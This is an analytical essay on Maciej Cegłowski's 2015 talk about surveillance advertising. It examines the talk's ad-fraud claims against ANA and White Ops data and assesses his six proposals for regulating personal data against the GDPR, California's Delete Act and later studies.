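# Maciej Cegłowski's "What Happens Next Will Amaze You" and its six proposals for regulating personal data

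## The talk's argument that advertising made the web a surveillance system

*What Happens Next Will Amaze You* is a talk about online advertising and privacy that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave on 14 September 2015 at Fremtidens Internet ("the internet of the future"), a conference in Copenhagen. Cegłowski, who was born in Warsaw and lives in San Francisco, worked for Yahoo before founding Pinboard in 2009. When he gave the talk, he made his living from Pinboard, a bookmarking service that charges its users and carries no advertising. The talk builds up to six proposals for new laws: rights to download personal data, to delete it and to take a device offline; a 90-day limit on keeping data that companies gather by observing people; a ban on tracking by outside advertising companies; and a legal way for companies to make binding privacy promises.

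Cegłowski opened with recent cases of surveillance and data theft. Two years earlier, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had disclosed how much of the world's communications the agency collected. In the months before the talk, hackers had taken the records of millions of users of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, and some of those users were facing extortion. Other intruders had taken the security questionnaires of at least 18 million applicants for US government jobs. Cegłowski argued that governments watch people out of fear and companies do it for money, and that each side's files complete the other's. The rest of the talk concerns commercial surveillance. Cegłowski said advertising had been fairly harmless for most of its history and had only recently come to depend on watching individuals.

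### How an advertisement finds a reader

Every reader of a printed newspaper sees the same advertisements, but a web page can load new ones each time someone opens it. It can also show different advertisements to different people, provided that somebody can tell those people apart.

Cookies made it possfor ad networks to track people across websites. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in the browser and the browser sends back on later visits. Online shops, for example, use cookies to remember what is in a basket. Most pages also load material from other companies' servers, and those companies can set cookies too. An ad network, which places advertisements on many publishers' sites, can therefore set a cookie when a person visits one of those sites and receive the same cookie back when they visit hundreds of others. Together, these records give the network a history of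 the sites visited in that browser.

Publishers sell much of their advertising space through automated auctions. As a page loads, the publisher's software sends an exchange a description of the page and whatever the publisher knows about the visitor. Programs acting for advertisers check the visitor against their own profiles and bid, and the winner's advertisement appears, all within a fraction of a second. The industry calls this programmatic buying and usually quotes prices per thousand impressions, where an impression is one showing of one advertisement. Retargeting means paying to advertise to people because of something they did earlier, such as leaving an online shop without buying the items in their basket.

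### Robots and the disappearing gain

According to Cegłowski, tracking at first raised advertisers' sales by fifteen, twenty, even thirty percent. But the money also attracted fraud. Publishers earn by the impression or the click, so a fraudster can set up a worthless website, sell ad space on it through an ad network, and send software ("bots") to view the ads. No one inspects the individual sales, and payments are automatic too.

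Early bots were simple scripts, and the networks caught them easily. Later ones ran real browsers, scrolled and moved the mouse. Eventually fraudsters took over home computers and disguised their bots with the owners' cookies and browsing histories. These bots filled real shopping baskets to attract expensive retargeted advertisements. The networks answered each step with scripts that examined every visitor's browser more closely, because detecting fake visitors required knowing more about the real ones. By Cegłowski's figures, fraud consumed between 10 and 50 percent of an advertising budget, so the extra sales were an illusion. Advertisers were again unsure which half of their money they were wasting, and the public had lost its privacy. The large networks and tracking firms profited, while small publishers and advertisers lost out because they could not afford the countermeasures.

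Cegłowski's text gives no source for either range of figures, and the conclusion depends on how they combine. Suppose that untracked advertising suffers no fraud and that an advertisement shown to a bot sells nothing. If tracking raises sales by a share *g* and fraud removes a share *f*, the advertiser ends up with (1 + *g*)(1 − *f*) times the original sales, and breaks even when *f* = *g*/(1 + *g*). Fraud therefore cancels a 30 percent gain at about 23 percent and a 15 percent gain at about 13 percent. Both thresholds fall within the range of 10 to 50 percent given for fraud. At 10 percent fraud, even the smaller gain leaves sales slightly above the original level, but at 50 percent the advertiser loses at least a third of the original sales.

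If fraud takes the same share of untracked advertising, the factor (1 − *f*) applies to both kinds and cancels out, so tracking keeps its full relative advantage however bad the fraud gets. A high rate of fraud by itself is therefore not evidence against tracking. Cegłowski also needs the premise that tracking and the automated market around it *cause* fraud that plainer advertising would avoid.

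The calculation also mixes two measures, since the gain is a share of sales and the loss is a share of budgets. If the 15 to 30 percent came from comparing actual receipts, it already reflects the loss to bots, which do not buy anything, so subtracting fraud counts that loss twice. Without a source, we cannot tell whether the figure was calculated this way.

### How much fraud there was

The most useful measurements from the time come from the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, and White Ops, which sells bot detection and so had an interest in finding bots. They attached detection code to ANA members' advertisements. The first round, reported in ANA (2014), covered 5.5 billion impressions from 36 advertisers over 60 days. Bots accounted for 11 percent of impressions for display advertisements (ordinary pictures and banners), 17 percent for those bought programmatically,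 19 percent for retargeted ones and 23 percent for video.

The second round, ANA and White Ops' *2015 Bot Baseline* (2016), ran through August and September 2015, and the Copenhagen talk fell in the middle of it. The share of bots ranged from 3 to 37 percent among 49 advertisers, and only a quarter of the advertisers had 9 percent or more. The typical participant was therefore below the lower threshold of 13 percent, and would have kept some of a 15 percent gain even on the assumption most favourable to Cegłowski. The 50 percent figure may have come from larger estimates then in circulation. In AdExchanger's *23% of Video Impressions Are Fraudulent and Other Fun Facts*, a trade press report on the first round, White Ops chief executive Michael Tiffany dismissed rivals' higher numbers as marketing.

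Cegłowski also said that bots notice when someone is monitoring them and scale down. The two rounds offer a rough check, because ANA and White Ops announced the first in advance and kept the second quiet. The overall rate hardly moved. (The two groups of advertisers differed, and half the impressions collected in 2015 dropped out because they came from phones or because the detection code did not load, so this is weak evidence.)

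The same data give more support to Cegłowski's causal premise. In the 2015 study, bots visited one advertiser's online shop to pick up the cookies that mark a person who has abandoned a basket. Bots then made up 38 percent of the shop's largest retargeting campaign and 7 to 22 percent of its other retargeting campaigns, compared with 3 to 10 percent for campaigns that did not retarget. This is the mechanism the talk describes, and it was recorded in the same month as the talk. In another retargeting campaign, infected computers that people were also using made up 5 percent of the browsers and produced about 92 percent of the bot traffic.

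At the 2014 average fraud rates of 19 percent for retargeted advertisements and 11 percent for display advertisements in general, a 30 percent gain shrinks to about 18 percent and a 15 percent gain to about 5 percent. For the shop's worst campaign, both gains become losses. Tracking did attract extra fraud, in bad cases enough to wipe out the benefit, but the averages do not support the claim that the benefit was an illusion across the market.

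Bot traffic had other causes too. ANA and White Ops found 39 percent more bots on display advertisements costing over $10 per thousand than on cheaper ones, which suggests that high prices attract bots, whatever the reason for the price. Traffic that publishers had bought from third parties to inflate their audience had more than three times the average share of bots, and buying traffic does not require cookies. The study also describes two similar advertisers that both used detection software. One bought almost nothing programmatically and made its suppliers disclose where their visitors came from; it had 3 percent bots. The other bought mostly programmatically and had 32 percent. This fits Cegłowski's complaint about automation, but it fits less well with the idea that fraud leaves the industry no choice except more tracking, since the first advertiser kept its bot share low largely through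 purchasing rules.

### Fraud rates in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures for invalid traffic, the industry's term for bots and other views that should not count, differ by a factor of more than a hundred. ANA (2026) puts it at 0.1 percent of programmatic spending in the second quarter of 2026. Pixalate's *Q2 2026 Ad Fraud Benchmarks Report for EMEA* (2026) reports 18 percent of web advertising traffic in the United Kingdom and 16 percent in Germany for the same quarter. In a November 2025 release, Pixalate, which sells fraud protection, gave global rates of 21 percent on the web and 33 percent in mobile apps for the third quarter of 2025.

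The figures differ partly because they count different things. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which covers the first quarter, matched about 21 billion impressions from 66 advertisers' purchase records with verification firms' findings. These large advertisers volunteered, and many probably filter their traffic before they pay. The benchmark separately counts inventory that the firms could not measure, which made up 8 percent of spending among the better-performing half of advertisers and 21 percent among the rest. Pixalate covers a far wider market, with over 120 billion impressions in one quarter of 2025, and its category includes more than fraud.

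The verification firms' verdicts are disputed. *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, a 2025 study by the advertising research company Adalytics, used records from three harmless web crawlers and found that they had been served advertisements from thousands of brands, including some that appeared to be paying for bot filters. One verification firm's code labelled crawlers as human 17 percent of the time when they openly declared themselves to be bots, and 77 percent of the time when they did not. DoubleVerify, another verification firm, replied that it had identified the bots in every example it was shown and had removed those impressions from the billable count. Adalytics had seen client invoices suggesting that some advertisers did pay, and reporters at AdExchanger considered the billing question unsettled. Because the crawlers committed no fraud, the study shows gaps in the filters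 but does not measure the rate of fraud.

If the ANA figure is right, fraud no longer reduces the gain from tracking, at least for careful buyers. If Pixalate's 21 percent is right and untracked advertising has no fraud, fraud wipes out a 15 percent gain and nearly all of a 30 percent gain. Bruce Schneier, the security writer whose book Cegłowski recommends in the talk, wrote in *Phone Pharming for Ad Fraud* (2019) that no one knows how common ad fraud is. That still seems true of the market as a whole.

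A side claim of the talk has firmer support. Cegłowski warned that sites that show unvetted material from strangers, selected at the last moment, are ideal for spreading malware. *Web Advertising and the Shark, revisited (and updated)* (2018), on DSHR's Blog, describes an experiment in which Brannon Dorsey put computing code into an advertisement and paid a network about $15 to show it. Within three hours the code was running in 117,852 browsers.

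### The bubble that has not burst

Cegłowski also said there was "absolutely an advertising bubble" and predicted that when it burst, desperate companies would sell the personal data they held to any buyer. In a follow-up essay, *The Advertising Bubble*, which DSHR's Blog quotes at length, he argued that more money was flowing out of online advertising than consumers were putting in. Investors were covering the difference, each betting on a different winner. The gap could close only if advertising took a larger share of each dollar people spent, or if people bought more.

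Others have found the market overvalued. A 2018 column in *The Economist*, summarised in the same post, calculated that American share prices implied a rise in advertising revenue from 1 percent of GDP to as much as 1.8 percent by 2027, compared with an average of 1.3 percent since 1980. The Oxford Internet Institute also calls online advertising a likely bubble and points to Procter & Gamble, which cut nearly $200 million from its online advertising in 2017 with little effect. That is decent evidence that one very large buyer was overpaying, but weak evidence about when, or whether, other buyers will stop.

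So far they have not. ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) puts worldwide programmatic spending, which is only one segment of the market, at $88 billion in 2023 and $104 billion in 2024, an 18 percent rise nine years after the talk. Cegłowski named no date, so the forecast cannot strictly be proved wrong. The second half of the prediction, the fire sale of data, remains untested because the first half has not happened. It may also have been the less important half, since companies were already free to sell what they had observed about people, as Cegłowski pointed out later in the talk, and did not have to be bankrupt to do so.

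### Why blockers and lawsuits would not be enough

Programmers turn first to technical remedies because they can build them without persuading judges or voters. Cegłowski compared ad blockers to mosquito repellent, which fails if even an inch of skin is left uncovered. Users have to trust the makers of blockers, who come under pressure to allow some advertisements, as Adblock Plus already did. Google's browser team was defending users against the advertising that funded its salaries. Above all, blockers worked in 2015 because few people had them. Publishers would fight back once blockers became common, and in the meantime the protection went to people with technical skills.

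This last objection applies more to tools that people must find and install than to a browser's default settings. Safari's users did not have to install anything when Apple added tracking prevention, and the advertising company Criteo expected to lose more than a fifth of its projected 2018 revenue, according to DSHR's Blog. But Apple could afford the change because it does not depend on advertising, so users got the protection because of one company's commercial position. This is roughly Cegłowski's point about Google, applied to a company with a different source of income.

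Lawsuits had other limits. European privacy law protected individuals but, in Cegłowski's view, did little against the surveillance of whole populations, which its drafters had never imagined. American litigants could use discrimination law against sites whose algorithms disadvantaged protected groups. Both routes were slow and expensive, and left judges to make binding policy in a technical field outside their expertise. Cegłowski's warning example was Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which courts ordered Google to remove links to information about people. Unelected experts were deciding case by case, and no one understood the full consequences.

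That left legislation, which many in Silicon Valley believed would ruin the internet. Cegłowski used aviation to argue that rules for a complicated technology can work. Eighty years of technical rules, with massive penalties for fraud, had made flying the safest way to travel, and passengers benefit without needing to know how a wing works. He used smoking to argue that such rules can be won against a rich industry. In 1973 smoke filled aircraft, offices and doctors' waiting rooms, and the tobacco companies looked unbeatable, but pressure, lawsuits, regulation and patience changed that over decades. Smoking is the closer parallel, because the damage from surveillance, as Cegłowski said, takes a long time to appear, and the people it harms may never learn which database was responsible. A plane crash is sudden and public, and investigators look for its cause.

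Cegłowski did not think just any law would do, and he called the European Union's cookie rule, which makes sites ask visitors before setting most cookies, a "regulatory disaster". When he asked who in the audience really understood what cookies meant for privacy, about ten people out of three hundred raised their hands, and he admitted that he did not fully understand it either. Yet under the rule, everyone had to decide on site after site, knowing that a page might be barely usable if they refused. A site could remember a refusal only by setting a cookie, so the people most careful about deleting cookies were asked most often. This is slightly less of a paradox than it sounds, because a cookie that records only the word "no" is identical for everyone who refuses and identifies nobody. The lasting objection is that the rule left companies' practices alone and made visitors do the work.

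The principles Cegłowski then set out read like a correction of this rule. He argued that laws should reduce the number of irrevocable decisions people have to make and restore some of the forgetting that happens naturally offline. They should state principles rather than name particular technologies, so that ordinary people can understand them. They should regulate what data companies store, because that is easier to define than the many ways of collecting it. Although a law applies in one jurisdiction, it should require a service to protect all its users equally, wherever they live and whatever their citizenship. Penalties should include serious civil fines binding on a company's directors and criminal charges for anyone who breaks the rules on purpose.

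### The attack on Silicon Valley, and the reception

The last part of the talk turns from privacy to the technology industry's record in San Francisco. Cegłowski said that after forty years of growth in the industry nearby, the city had people sleeping in the streets and schools that parents avoided. The industry had not caused these problems, he said, but it had done nothing to fix them, and was instead producing luxury mattress companies and a service that moves customers' rubbish bins to the kerb. He compared venture capitalists to the central planners of communist Poland, who also handed out other people's money and promised a shining future. He mocked Bill Maris of Google Ventures for hoping to live forever and Elon Musk for wanting to detonate nuclear weapons on Mars. These criticisms don't address whether a 90-day limit would work, but they explain why Cegłowski would not trust the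 industry to go unregulated. He thought an industry that cannot make its own city livable has no claim to redesign everyone else's life without supervision.

The talk spread quickly among people who write about technology. Longform, which recommends long non-fiction, picked it on 24 September 2015. The technology blog Pixel Envy called it terrific, and the writer Ben Werdmuller called it a must-read. A blog post with the same title as the talk called for politicians to start putting all six proposals into law and suggested a seventh, on sales tax for online shops. Boing Boing's *Botwars vs ad-tech* (2015) did not agree with every proposal but found them "provocative and plausible". One commenter on that post, who used advertising to sell services, defended advertising because well-written copy brings in clients. Cegłowski could have accepted that defence, since he wanted to keep the advertisements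 and remove the tracking.

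## Powers for users: download, delete, disconnect and rely on a promise

Four of the six proposals would give people power over companies by letting them get a copy of their data, delete it, take a device offline with a switch, and enforce a company's promise. The exact wording matters a good deal, and it appears in Cegłowski's *Six Fixes* (2015), a one-page version of the programme.

The European Union's Data Protection Directive of 1995 already included rights of access and erasure, twenty years before the Copenhagen talk, as the American law professor Daniel Solove recounts in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016, kept both and added data portability, the right to receive one's records in a commonly used format. For Europeans in 2015, Cegłowski's right to download would therefore mainly have added the usable format.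 For most Americans, the rights to download and delete would both have been new. California passed the first broad state consumer privacy law in 2018.

### Downloading the file

The right to download covers any data that people give a website or that the site collects by observing them. The observed data matter more, because people roughly know what they have typed into a form. Cegłowski said that study after study had found that people underestimate how closely companies watch them, and he expected the downloaded files to correct this. He also expected the right to have a benefit even if nobody read the files, because a company must work out where it keeps a person's data before it can provide them.

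His example in the talk, as published on Idle Words, was the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. In Cegłowski's telling, Schrems sued Facebook, which stonewalled and said it was technically unable to comply, but he eventually obtained a CD containing 1,200 pages of material. Cegłowski said he was sure Facebook had to change its internal systems as a result, though he offered this as a guess.

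The 2015 wording leaves out data that a site has bought from someone else. Cegłowski addressed this in his written testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy (Senate hearing)* (Idle Words, 2019). He wanted people to be able to download and correct whatever data brokers had supplied about them, much as Americans can already see and correct their credit files. On paper, the GDPR goes further than the 2015 proposal. *Fulfilling data access obligations* (Hase, Ausloos and colleagues, 2024) describes the GDPR's right of access as a right to a copy of all the personal data a platform processes about someone.

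Using the right is harder. For *Generating Practices* (2022), Petelka, Oreglia and colleagues had 19 people in India, the United Kingdom and the United States make 38 requests to 11 companies. Google, Facebook and Spotify sent data to people in all three countries, and Amazon did so everywhere except India. The data often came at once, and otherwise within about two weeks. These companies were already doing part of what Cegłowski wanted, which was to treat users equally wherever they live. Most of the national companies that sent data did so within 23 days, but Alaska Airlines took more than 18 months.

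The study's failed first attempt may be its most useful result. More than 30 people passed the screening survey, but most dropped out when the researchers asked them to request their data, and only 7 finished. The researchers then interviewed 12 other people by video as they made their requests, helping when they got stuck, and all 12 finished. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own circles. But most participants had been to graduate school and several could program, so the general public would probably find the process harder.

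The downloaded file may also be incomplete. Hase and colleagues reviewed twelve research projects in which volunteers downloaded their data from platforms such as YouTube and TikTok and donated it to science. In all twelve, the platforms gave no information about whether the files were complete. This weakens the educational purpose of the right to download, because a file with undisclosed gaps can make its reader think that a company knows less than it does.

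The right to download obliges a company to gather someone's searches, locations and purchases into one package, which a stalker or blackmailer could obtain by posing as that person. Cegłowski proposed no identity check. When Hase and colleagues tested six platforms in May 2024, WhatsApp required nothing more from signed-in users, while Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube asked for the password again before the download. X could demand a copy of an identity document, which is safer but makes people hand over another sensitive record to see the ones the company already has. Data brokers would find it even harder to verify identity, because the people in their files never opened an account and have no password.

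### Deleting the account

The right to delete would let people remove their account and all associated personal information from any website, whenever they wanted. Many services instead use what programmers call soft deletion, which marks an account as deleted and hides it but keeps the record in the database. Programmers like this because they can reverse a mistake. Cegłowski admitted that his own company, Pinboard, did it too.

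Backups are a second obstacle, because a site that really erases a record still has it in older copies of the database, which some sites keep indefinitely. Cegłowski accepted that a right to delete would limit how long companies could keep backups, and he thought this was a good thing.

Ashley Madison, the hacked dating site, charged users a fee to delete their accounts and then, according to Cegłowski, did not delete them. Under his rule, he said, its chief executive would be on trial and facing jail. The case is not a very good test of the right to delete, since taking money for a deletion and not carrying it out looks like fraud even without a new right. The right would make more difference at the many sites that keep all their users' data and neither charge for deletion nor promise it.

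As worded, Cegłowski's right to delete has no exceptions. A trader who had cheated customers could delete the evidence along with the account. The GDPR's right to erasure is narrower. People need one of six grounds, such as withdrawing the consent on which a company relied, and the company can refuse under five exceptions, which include legal claims, legal duties to keep records, and freedom of expression. Cegłowski's version is easier to understand, which was one of his aims, but some of the GDPR's complexity protects other people.

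His version is also narrower because it ties deletion to a person's own account. That leaves judges less room to stretch it into a power over what others publish, such as the "right to be forgotten", which he had attacked. Solove notes that the EU's top court derived that right in 2014 from the existing right to erasure, although it hides search results without deleting anything.

In 2025, European regulators examined how erasure works in practice. The EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which collects findings from 32 authorities and answers from 764 organisations. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". Some organisations thought they had complied once a user could delete a profile or an app, even though they kept the user's account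 and possibly other data in their own systems. This is soft deletion, still in use ten years after the talk. Half the authorities had concerns about backups, and many organisations had no specific procedure for them. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup can be unwise, because companies need intact copies after an attack. It recommends recording erasure requests and reapplying them whenever a company restores an old copy.

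More than half of the organisations were public bodies, and in several countries few of the organisations that the authorities contacted replied, so the review is weak evidence about the advertising industry.

### California's Delete Act

California has tried to let people delete their data in one step. Its Delete Act, which became law in October 2023, applies to data brokers. In *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, defines these as businesses that gather and sell personal information people did not give them directly. The agency's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, opened to residents on 1 January 2026.

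The platform deals with the identity problem by splitting it up. A separate state system confirms that someone lives in California and passes on only that fact. The resident then enters identifiers such as an email address and phone number, and DROP turns them into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and compare the two, so they learn whose data to delete only where the codes match. Since 1 August 2026 they have had to check the platform at least every 45 days, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. (The method suits deletion better than downloading. If an impostor gets through, a broker loses a record, whereas a mistaken download would give a stranger the whole file.)

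By early October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), over 550,000 people had signed up, and the platform covered more than 650 brokers. At least one broker had deleted data on 99 percent of these people, and at least 100 had deleted data on 70 percent. The deletion figures come from the brokers' own reports, and the law does not require independent audits until 2028. Brokers may also keep exempt information, such as anything from public records. Those who had signed up made up between 1 and 2 percent of the state's population.

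The penalties come close to the "teeth" Cegłowski asked for. In *California's First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*, the law firm Manatt reports a fine of $200 per consumer per day for ignoring requests. A broker that ignored every request for one day could in theory owe $110 million. Actual fines have been far smaller. Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers* reports a $36,400 fine for a broker that registered late.

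Other businesses come under California's general privacy law, where the right to delete is still weaker than the one Cegłowski proposed. A business can refuse to delete data that it obtained from a third party. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced a new law that closes this gap from 1 January 2027. The law also lets businesses keep a list of people who have asked for deletion. A company needs this record to recognise those people in the next batch of data it buys and keep them deleted.

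### The off switch

Cegłowski proposed that any device with wireless internet access have a switch that physically disconnects its antenna, and that the device keep working with the switch off. His examples include toasters, baby monitors and sport-utility vehicles. He wanted a foolproof way to disconnect them. A menu setting is not foolproof, because an intruder who controls the software can make a device appear offline while it keeps transmitting.

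The proposal fits poorly with the principles Cegłowski had just laid down. He wanted lawmakers to regulate what companies store, however they collect it, and to avoid naming particular technologies. Here he regulates collection and names a particular part. The best defence is that some of the harm doesn't depend on storage, since a stranger who takes over an appliance can do damage without keeping any data.

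His example was a Samsung refrigerator with a calendar on its door. The refrigerator failed to verify the server it was connecting to, which exposed its owner's Gmail password. A switch would have protected only owners who had already disconnected the refrigerator and given up its calendar. Most owners would leave it connected if they had paid extra for the connection.

A car that calls the emergency services by itself after a crash can still drive with its antenna disconnected, so it meets the wording of the proposal, but it can no longer call for help when the driver is unconscious. Passengers who didn't disconnect the antenna bear that risk too. A law could exempt the emergency system, but then a working antenna stays in the car, and the owner has to trust the manufacturer not to transmit at other times. Giving the emergency system its own antenna and a circuit that only a crash can close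 would keep most of the benefit, but it would require a more detailed rule than Cegłowski's one sentence, and probably inspectors.

The rule is also hard to apply to devices that depend on a remote server. A thermostat has what Cegłowski called a "dumb" form, but a speaker that sends every spoken command to a server for interpretation may not. Read strictly, the rule bans the speaker. If the law instead exempts any function that needs a server, manufacturers can avoid the rule by moving functions there, as a thermostat maker could do with the heating schedule. A sensible compromise would require a device to do offline whatever it reasonably could with its own parts, though someone would have to judge what is reasonable for each product. Even so, appliances would keep working if the manufacturer closed its servers, a benefit to owners that Cegłowski did not mention.

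### Promises that are painful to break

Privacy promises would be voluntary but legally binding. Cegłowski wanted website owners to be able to commit to which data they gather, when they delete it and how they use it. One of his examples was a promise to delete photos completely within a minute of the user pressing the delete button. He modelled the idea on Creative Commons, an organisation founded in 2001 whose ready-made licences let authors permit, for example, any non-commercial use of their work.

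Snapchat showed why ordinary promises were too weak. The company told users that their photographs would disappear after a few seconds but, in Cegłowski's account, kept them on its servers for much longer, along with location data it had claimed not to collect. In 2014 it settled with the US Federal Trade Commission, paying no fine but agreeing to let the regulator monitor its privacy practices for twenty years.

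In 2019 Cegłowski asked the Senate for a law that would impose stiff fines on his own company, Pinboard, if it broke a promise, with criminal liability for outright fraud. He had a commercial reason to want this, since Pinboard sells privacy. Terms of service usually let a company change them at any time, so customers cannot tell an honest promise from a dishonest one. Binding promises would also test whether people value privacy enough to pay for it, as some do for organic fruit. He conceded that the technology companies might be right that people prefer free services even if they lose privacy by using them.

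The comparison with Creative Commons is imperfect because broken privacy promises are harder to detect. An author can often find an unauthorised copy because someone has published it, but users cannot look inside a company's database to check whether their photos have been deleted. Fines will not deter a company that expects to go undetected, so the scheme also needs audits or protection for whistleblowers. Fines also mean little to a company with no money left, and Cegłowski had predicted that failing companies would sell their data to anyone, so the promise would have to bind whoever acquires the data.

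A technical standard now addresses part of this problem by letting users propose the terms, whereas in Cegłowski's proposal the company writes the promise. The engineering body IEEE (2026) published the standard, IEEE 7012 or MyTerms, in January 2026, and it makes the same comparison with Creative Commons. A person's software points to one or more standard agreements from a list maintained by a neutral, non-commercial organisation. The service accepts one of them without negotiation, and both sides sign electronically. Each keeps a matching record that it can use as evidence in a dispute, including in court.

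A technical standard cannot make a company sign, however, and it does not set fines. Supporters hope European law will help pressure companies to sign. The EU has proposed a new GDPR article that would require websites to respect choices people express automatically through software. In *Digital Omnibus Article 88b needs to be about contract, not just consent*, ProjectVRM, a group that promotes MyTerms, argues that the article should also cover contracts of this kind.

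### Can individual rights solve a collective problem?

Solove thinks rights like these can only play a supporting role. People would have to use them separately with hundreds or thousands of organisations, and most lack the time. They also lack the knowledge to weigh the immediate benefit of a service against a vague and changing risk to their data. Much personal data also concerns several people at once, so someone who uploads an address book makes a decision for everyone in it.

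Cegłowski had come to much the same view of consent by 2019. His Senate testimony, posted on Idle Words, describes a European weather page that asked visitors to share data with 119 companies and made them wait two minutes while it processed their answer. He spent an hour on the policies linked from the blogging site Tumblr, which had 201 advertising partners, and still could not say what it tracked. He argued that refusing was often unrealistic when schools used Facebook to reach parents and some landlords asked to see applicants' accounts.

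This rested on Cegłowski's distinction between two meanings of privacy. The first is the protection of particular records from people who should not see them, which he conceded the large technology companies do well. The second, which he calls ambient privacy, is a part of life that nobody permanently records, at home but also at work, in church or at a club. People cannot secure ambient privacy by opting out, just as someone who refuses to drive still lives in a city built for cars.

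The evidence on chores mostly favours Solove. Most of the organisations in the European review had received no erasure requests in two years. That also limits the benefit Cegłowski hoped for, that requests would force companies to keep track of their data. Solove grants that handling requests can improve a company's practices, but the EDPB found that small organisations with few or no requests were unlikely to have a procedure for handling them.

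The best reply is that much of the burden comes from how lawmakers design the rights. CalPrivacy estimates that DROP takes under ten minutes to fill in. At ten minutes each, separate requests to 650 brokers would take about 108 hours. The platform also partly answers the objection about knowledge, because a person can want every broker to delete their file without understanding what each one does. People can also use access rights collectively. The data donation projects pool many people's files to study things that no single file reveals, such as how people come across political news. Petelka and colleagues mention a collective effort that failed, a German campaign that collected people's credit files to work out a credit bureau's scoring formula.

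These powers do not help the people in someone else's address book, and they do not restore ambient privacy, because a person who deletes a file today will produce new records tomorrow. Solove proposes adding rules that bind companies whether or not anyone complains. Cegłowski's programme already contained two such rules: a time limit on stored observations and a ban on tracking by outside advertising companies. These rules have to protect people where individual requests cannot.

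## Limits on keeping behavioural data and on tracking by ad networks

Both rules follow from Cegłowski's principle that the law should govern what companies store. Lawmakers could also regulate what companies collect or how they use it. For example, a phone app might detect that its user is visiting a cancer clinic. A rule on collection would stop the app from reading the phone's location. A rule on storage would let it read the location but make the company delete the record after a fixed time. A rule on use would let the company keep the record indefinitely but forbid certain uses, such as setting insurance prices.

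In the talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski preferred regulating the storage of data to regulating its collection because there are "a thousand and one ways to collect data". Unlike a law against cookies, a law on stored data would still apply when companies adopted new tracking techniques.

The 2015 wording of the storage limit doesn't mention conclusions that companies draw from behavioural data. Unless the limit covers them too, a company could, after 90 days, delete the list of pages a woman has read but keep the label "expecting a baby", which its software inferred from that list.

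The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum defended rules on collection. Her *Deregulating Collection* (2017) challenges what she calls big data exceptionalism, the view that large data sets are so useful that the law should leave collection alone and regulate only use. In a lecture abstract, *Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?* (University of Pennsylvania, 2016), she is suspicious of how well this view suits the information industry. Her main argument, as Schneier (2016) summarises it in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*, is that holding data about people gives the holder the ability to interfere in their affairs. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this ability domination, and Nissenbaum considers it a harm even if the holder never uses it.

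One reader of Schneier's post replied that governments are physically able to do far worse than read email, and that the law holds them back. If domination means having the legal authority to interfere, rules on how data is used are enough. But these rules have the same weakness as privacy promises, since outsiders rarely notice when a company breaks them. A storage limit requires less trust, because nobody can misuse or steal a record that no longer exists.

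A 90-day limit on keeping behavioural data still leaves a company with the power Nissenbaum describes for those 90 days, and some harms happen in less than a second. A shop can raise its price for a visitor from a rich neighbourhood without storing any data. Cegłowski (2019), in *Privacy Rights and Data Collection in a Digital Economy*, accepted that regulation would also have to cover how data is used, because companies could now infer facts people had never disclosed.

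### What counts as behavioural data

The fourth of the *Six Fixes* would require companies to delete behavioural data after 90 days and bar them from selling it or sharing it with third parties. Cegłowski defines behavioural data as anything a company obtains by observing users that they did not expressly provide. His examples include IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), inferred location, pulse rate, facial expression and the pages a person clicks on.

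The talk's examples of behavioural data also include recent search queries and the contents of a shopping cart, although users enter both themselves. Including searches can be defended, because somebody who types "divorce lawyer" wants a list of lawyers and does not mean to tell the company about their marriage. The user provides the words, but the company observes that this person searched for them on a particular evening.

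The shopping cart is a harder case, since people put things in it so that the shop will remember them. Read literally, the rule would empty a cart that someone had been filling for four months but not a wish list on the same site. A better test might be whether the user asked the company to keep the information. That would protect the cart but also encourage companies to put a "save my history" button on everything, and consent would again decide most cases.

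The proposals would cause a different problem for security logs. IP addresses are on Cegłowski's list, so a site would have to delete the record of who connected to it after 90 days, even if it discovered a break-in on day 100. The ban on sharing would also stop it from warning other sites about an attacker's address. When Yahoo adopted its own 90-day limit in 2008, it made exceptions for fraud, security and legal obligations, under which it would typically keep data for six months (Schwartz, *Yahoo One-Ups Google With 90 Day Data Retention Policy*). A law would need similar exceptions, but it would also have to limit them, since a company could otherwise call almost any log a security log.

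### What happened when search engines kept less

Three changes in how long Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing kept their search logs let economists test what old data is worth. In April 2008 an advisory group of European data protection authorities urged search engines to keep their logs for a shorter time. Yahoo cut its period from 13 months to 3 that December, and Bing cut its period from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. Yahoo then raised its period to 18 months in April 2011.

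Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Search Engines and Data Retention*, tested whether search results got worse. They had no direct measure of quality, so they used data on where British users went next. Someone who leaves a search engine for another search page has probably not found what they wanted. They compared these repeat searches before and after each change, and allowed for seasonal shifts by using the engines that had not changed their policy as a comparison. They found no statistically significant effect from either cut, or from Yahoo's later increase, over windows of two, four or six months.

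The study also describes the likely effects as small, a description its data support better for Bing than for Yahoo. The average search site in the data received 0.85 percent of the clicks leaving a search engine. In the two-month comparison, the 95 percent margin of error for Bing allows that share to rise by at most about 0.03 percentage points. For Yahoo it allows a rise of about 0.22 points, which would be a quarter more repeat searches. Only the Yahoo case tests the 90-day limit Cegłowski proposes, so the study's evidence on that limit is weaker than its evidence on Bing.

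The changes were also milder than deletion. The search engines mostly anonymised their logs, for example by removing IP addresses, and could still learn from the queries. Google, the market leader, changed nothing in this period. Chiou and Tucker acknowledge that their measure may miss finer differences in quality, and that old data may have other uses, such as preventing fraud.

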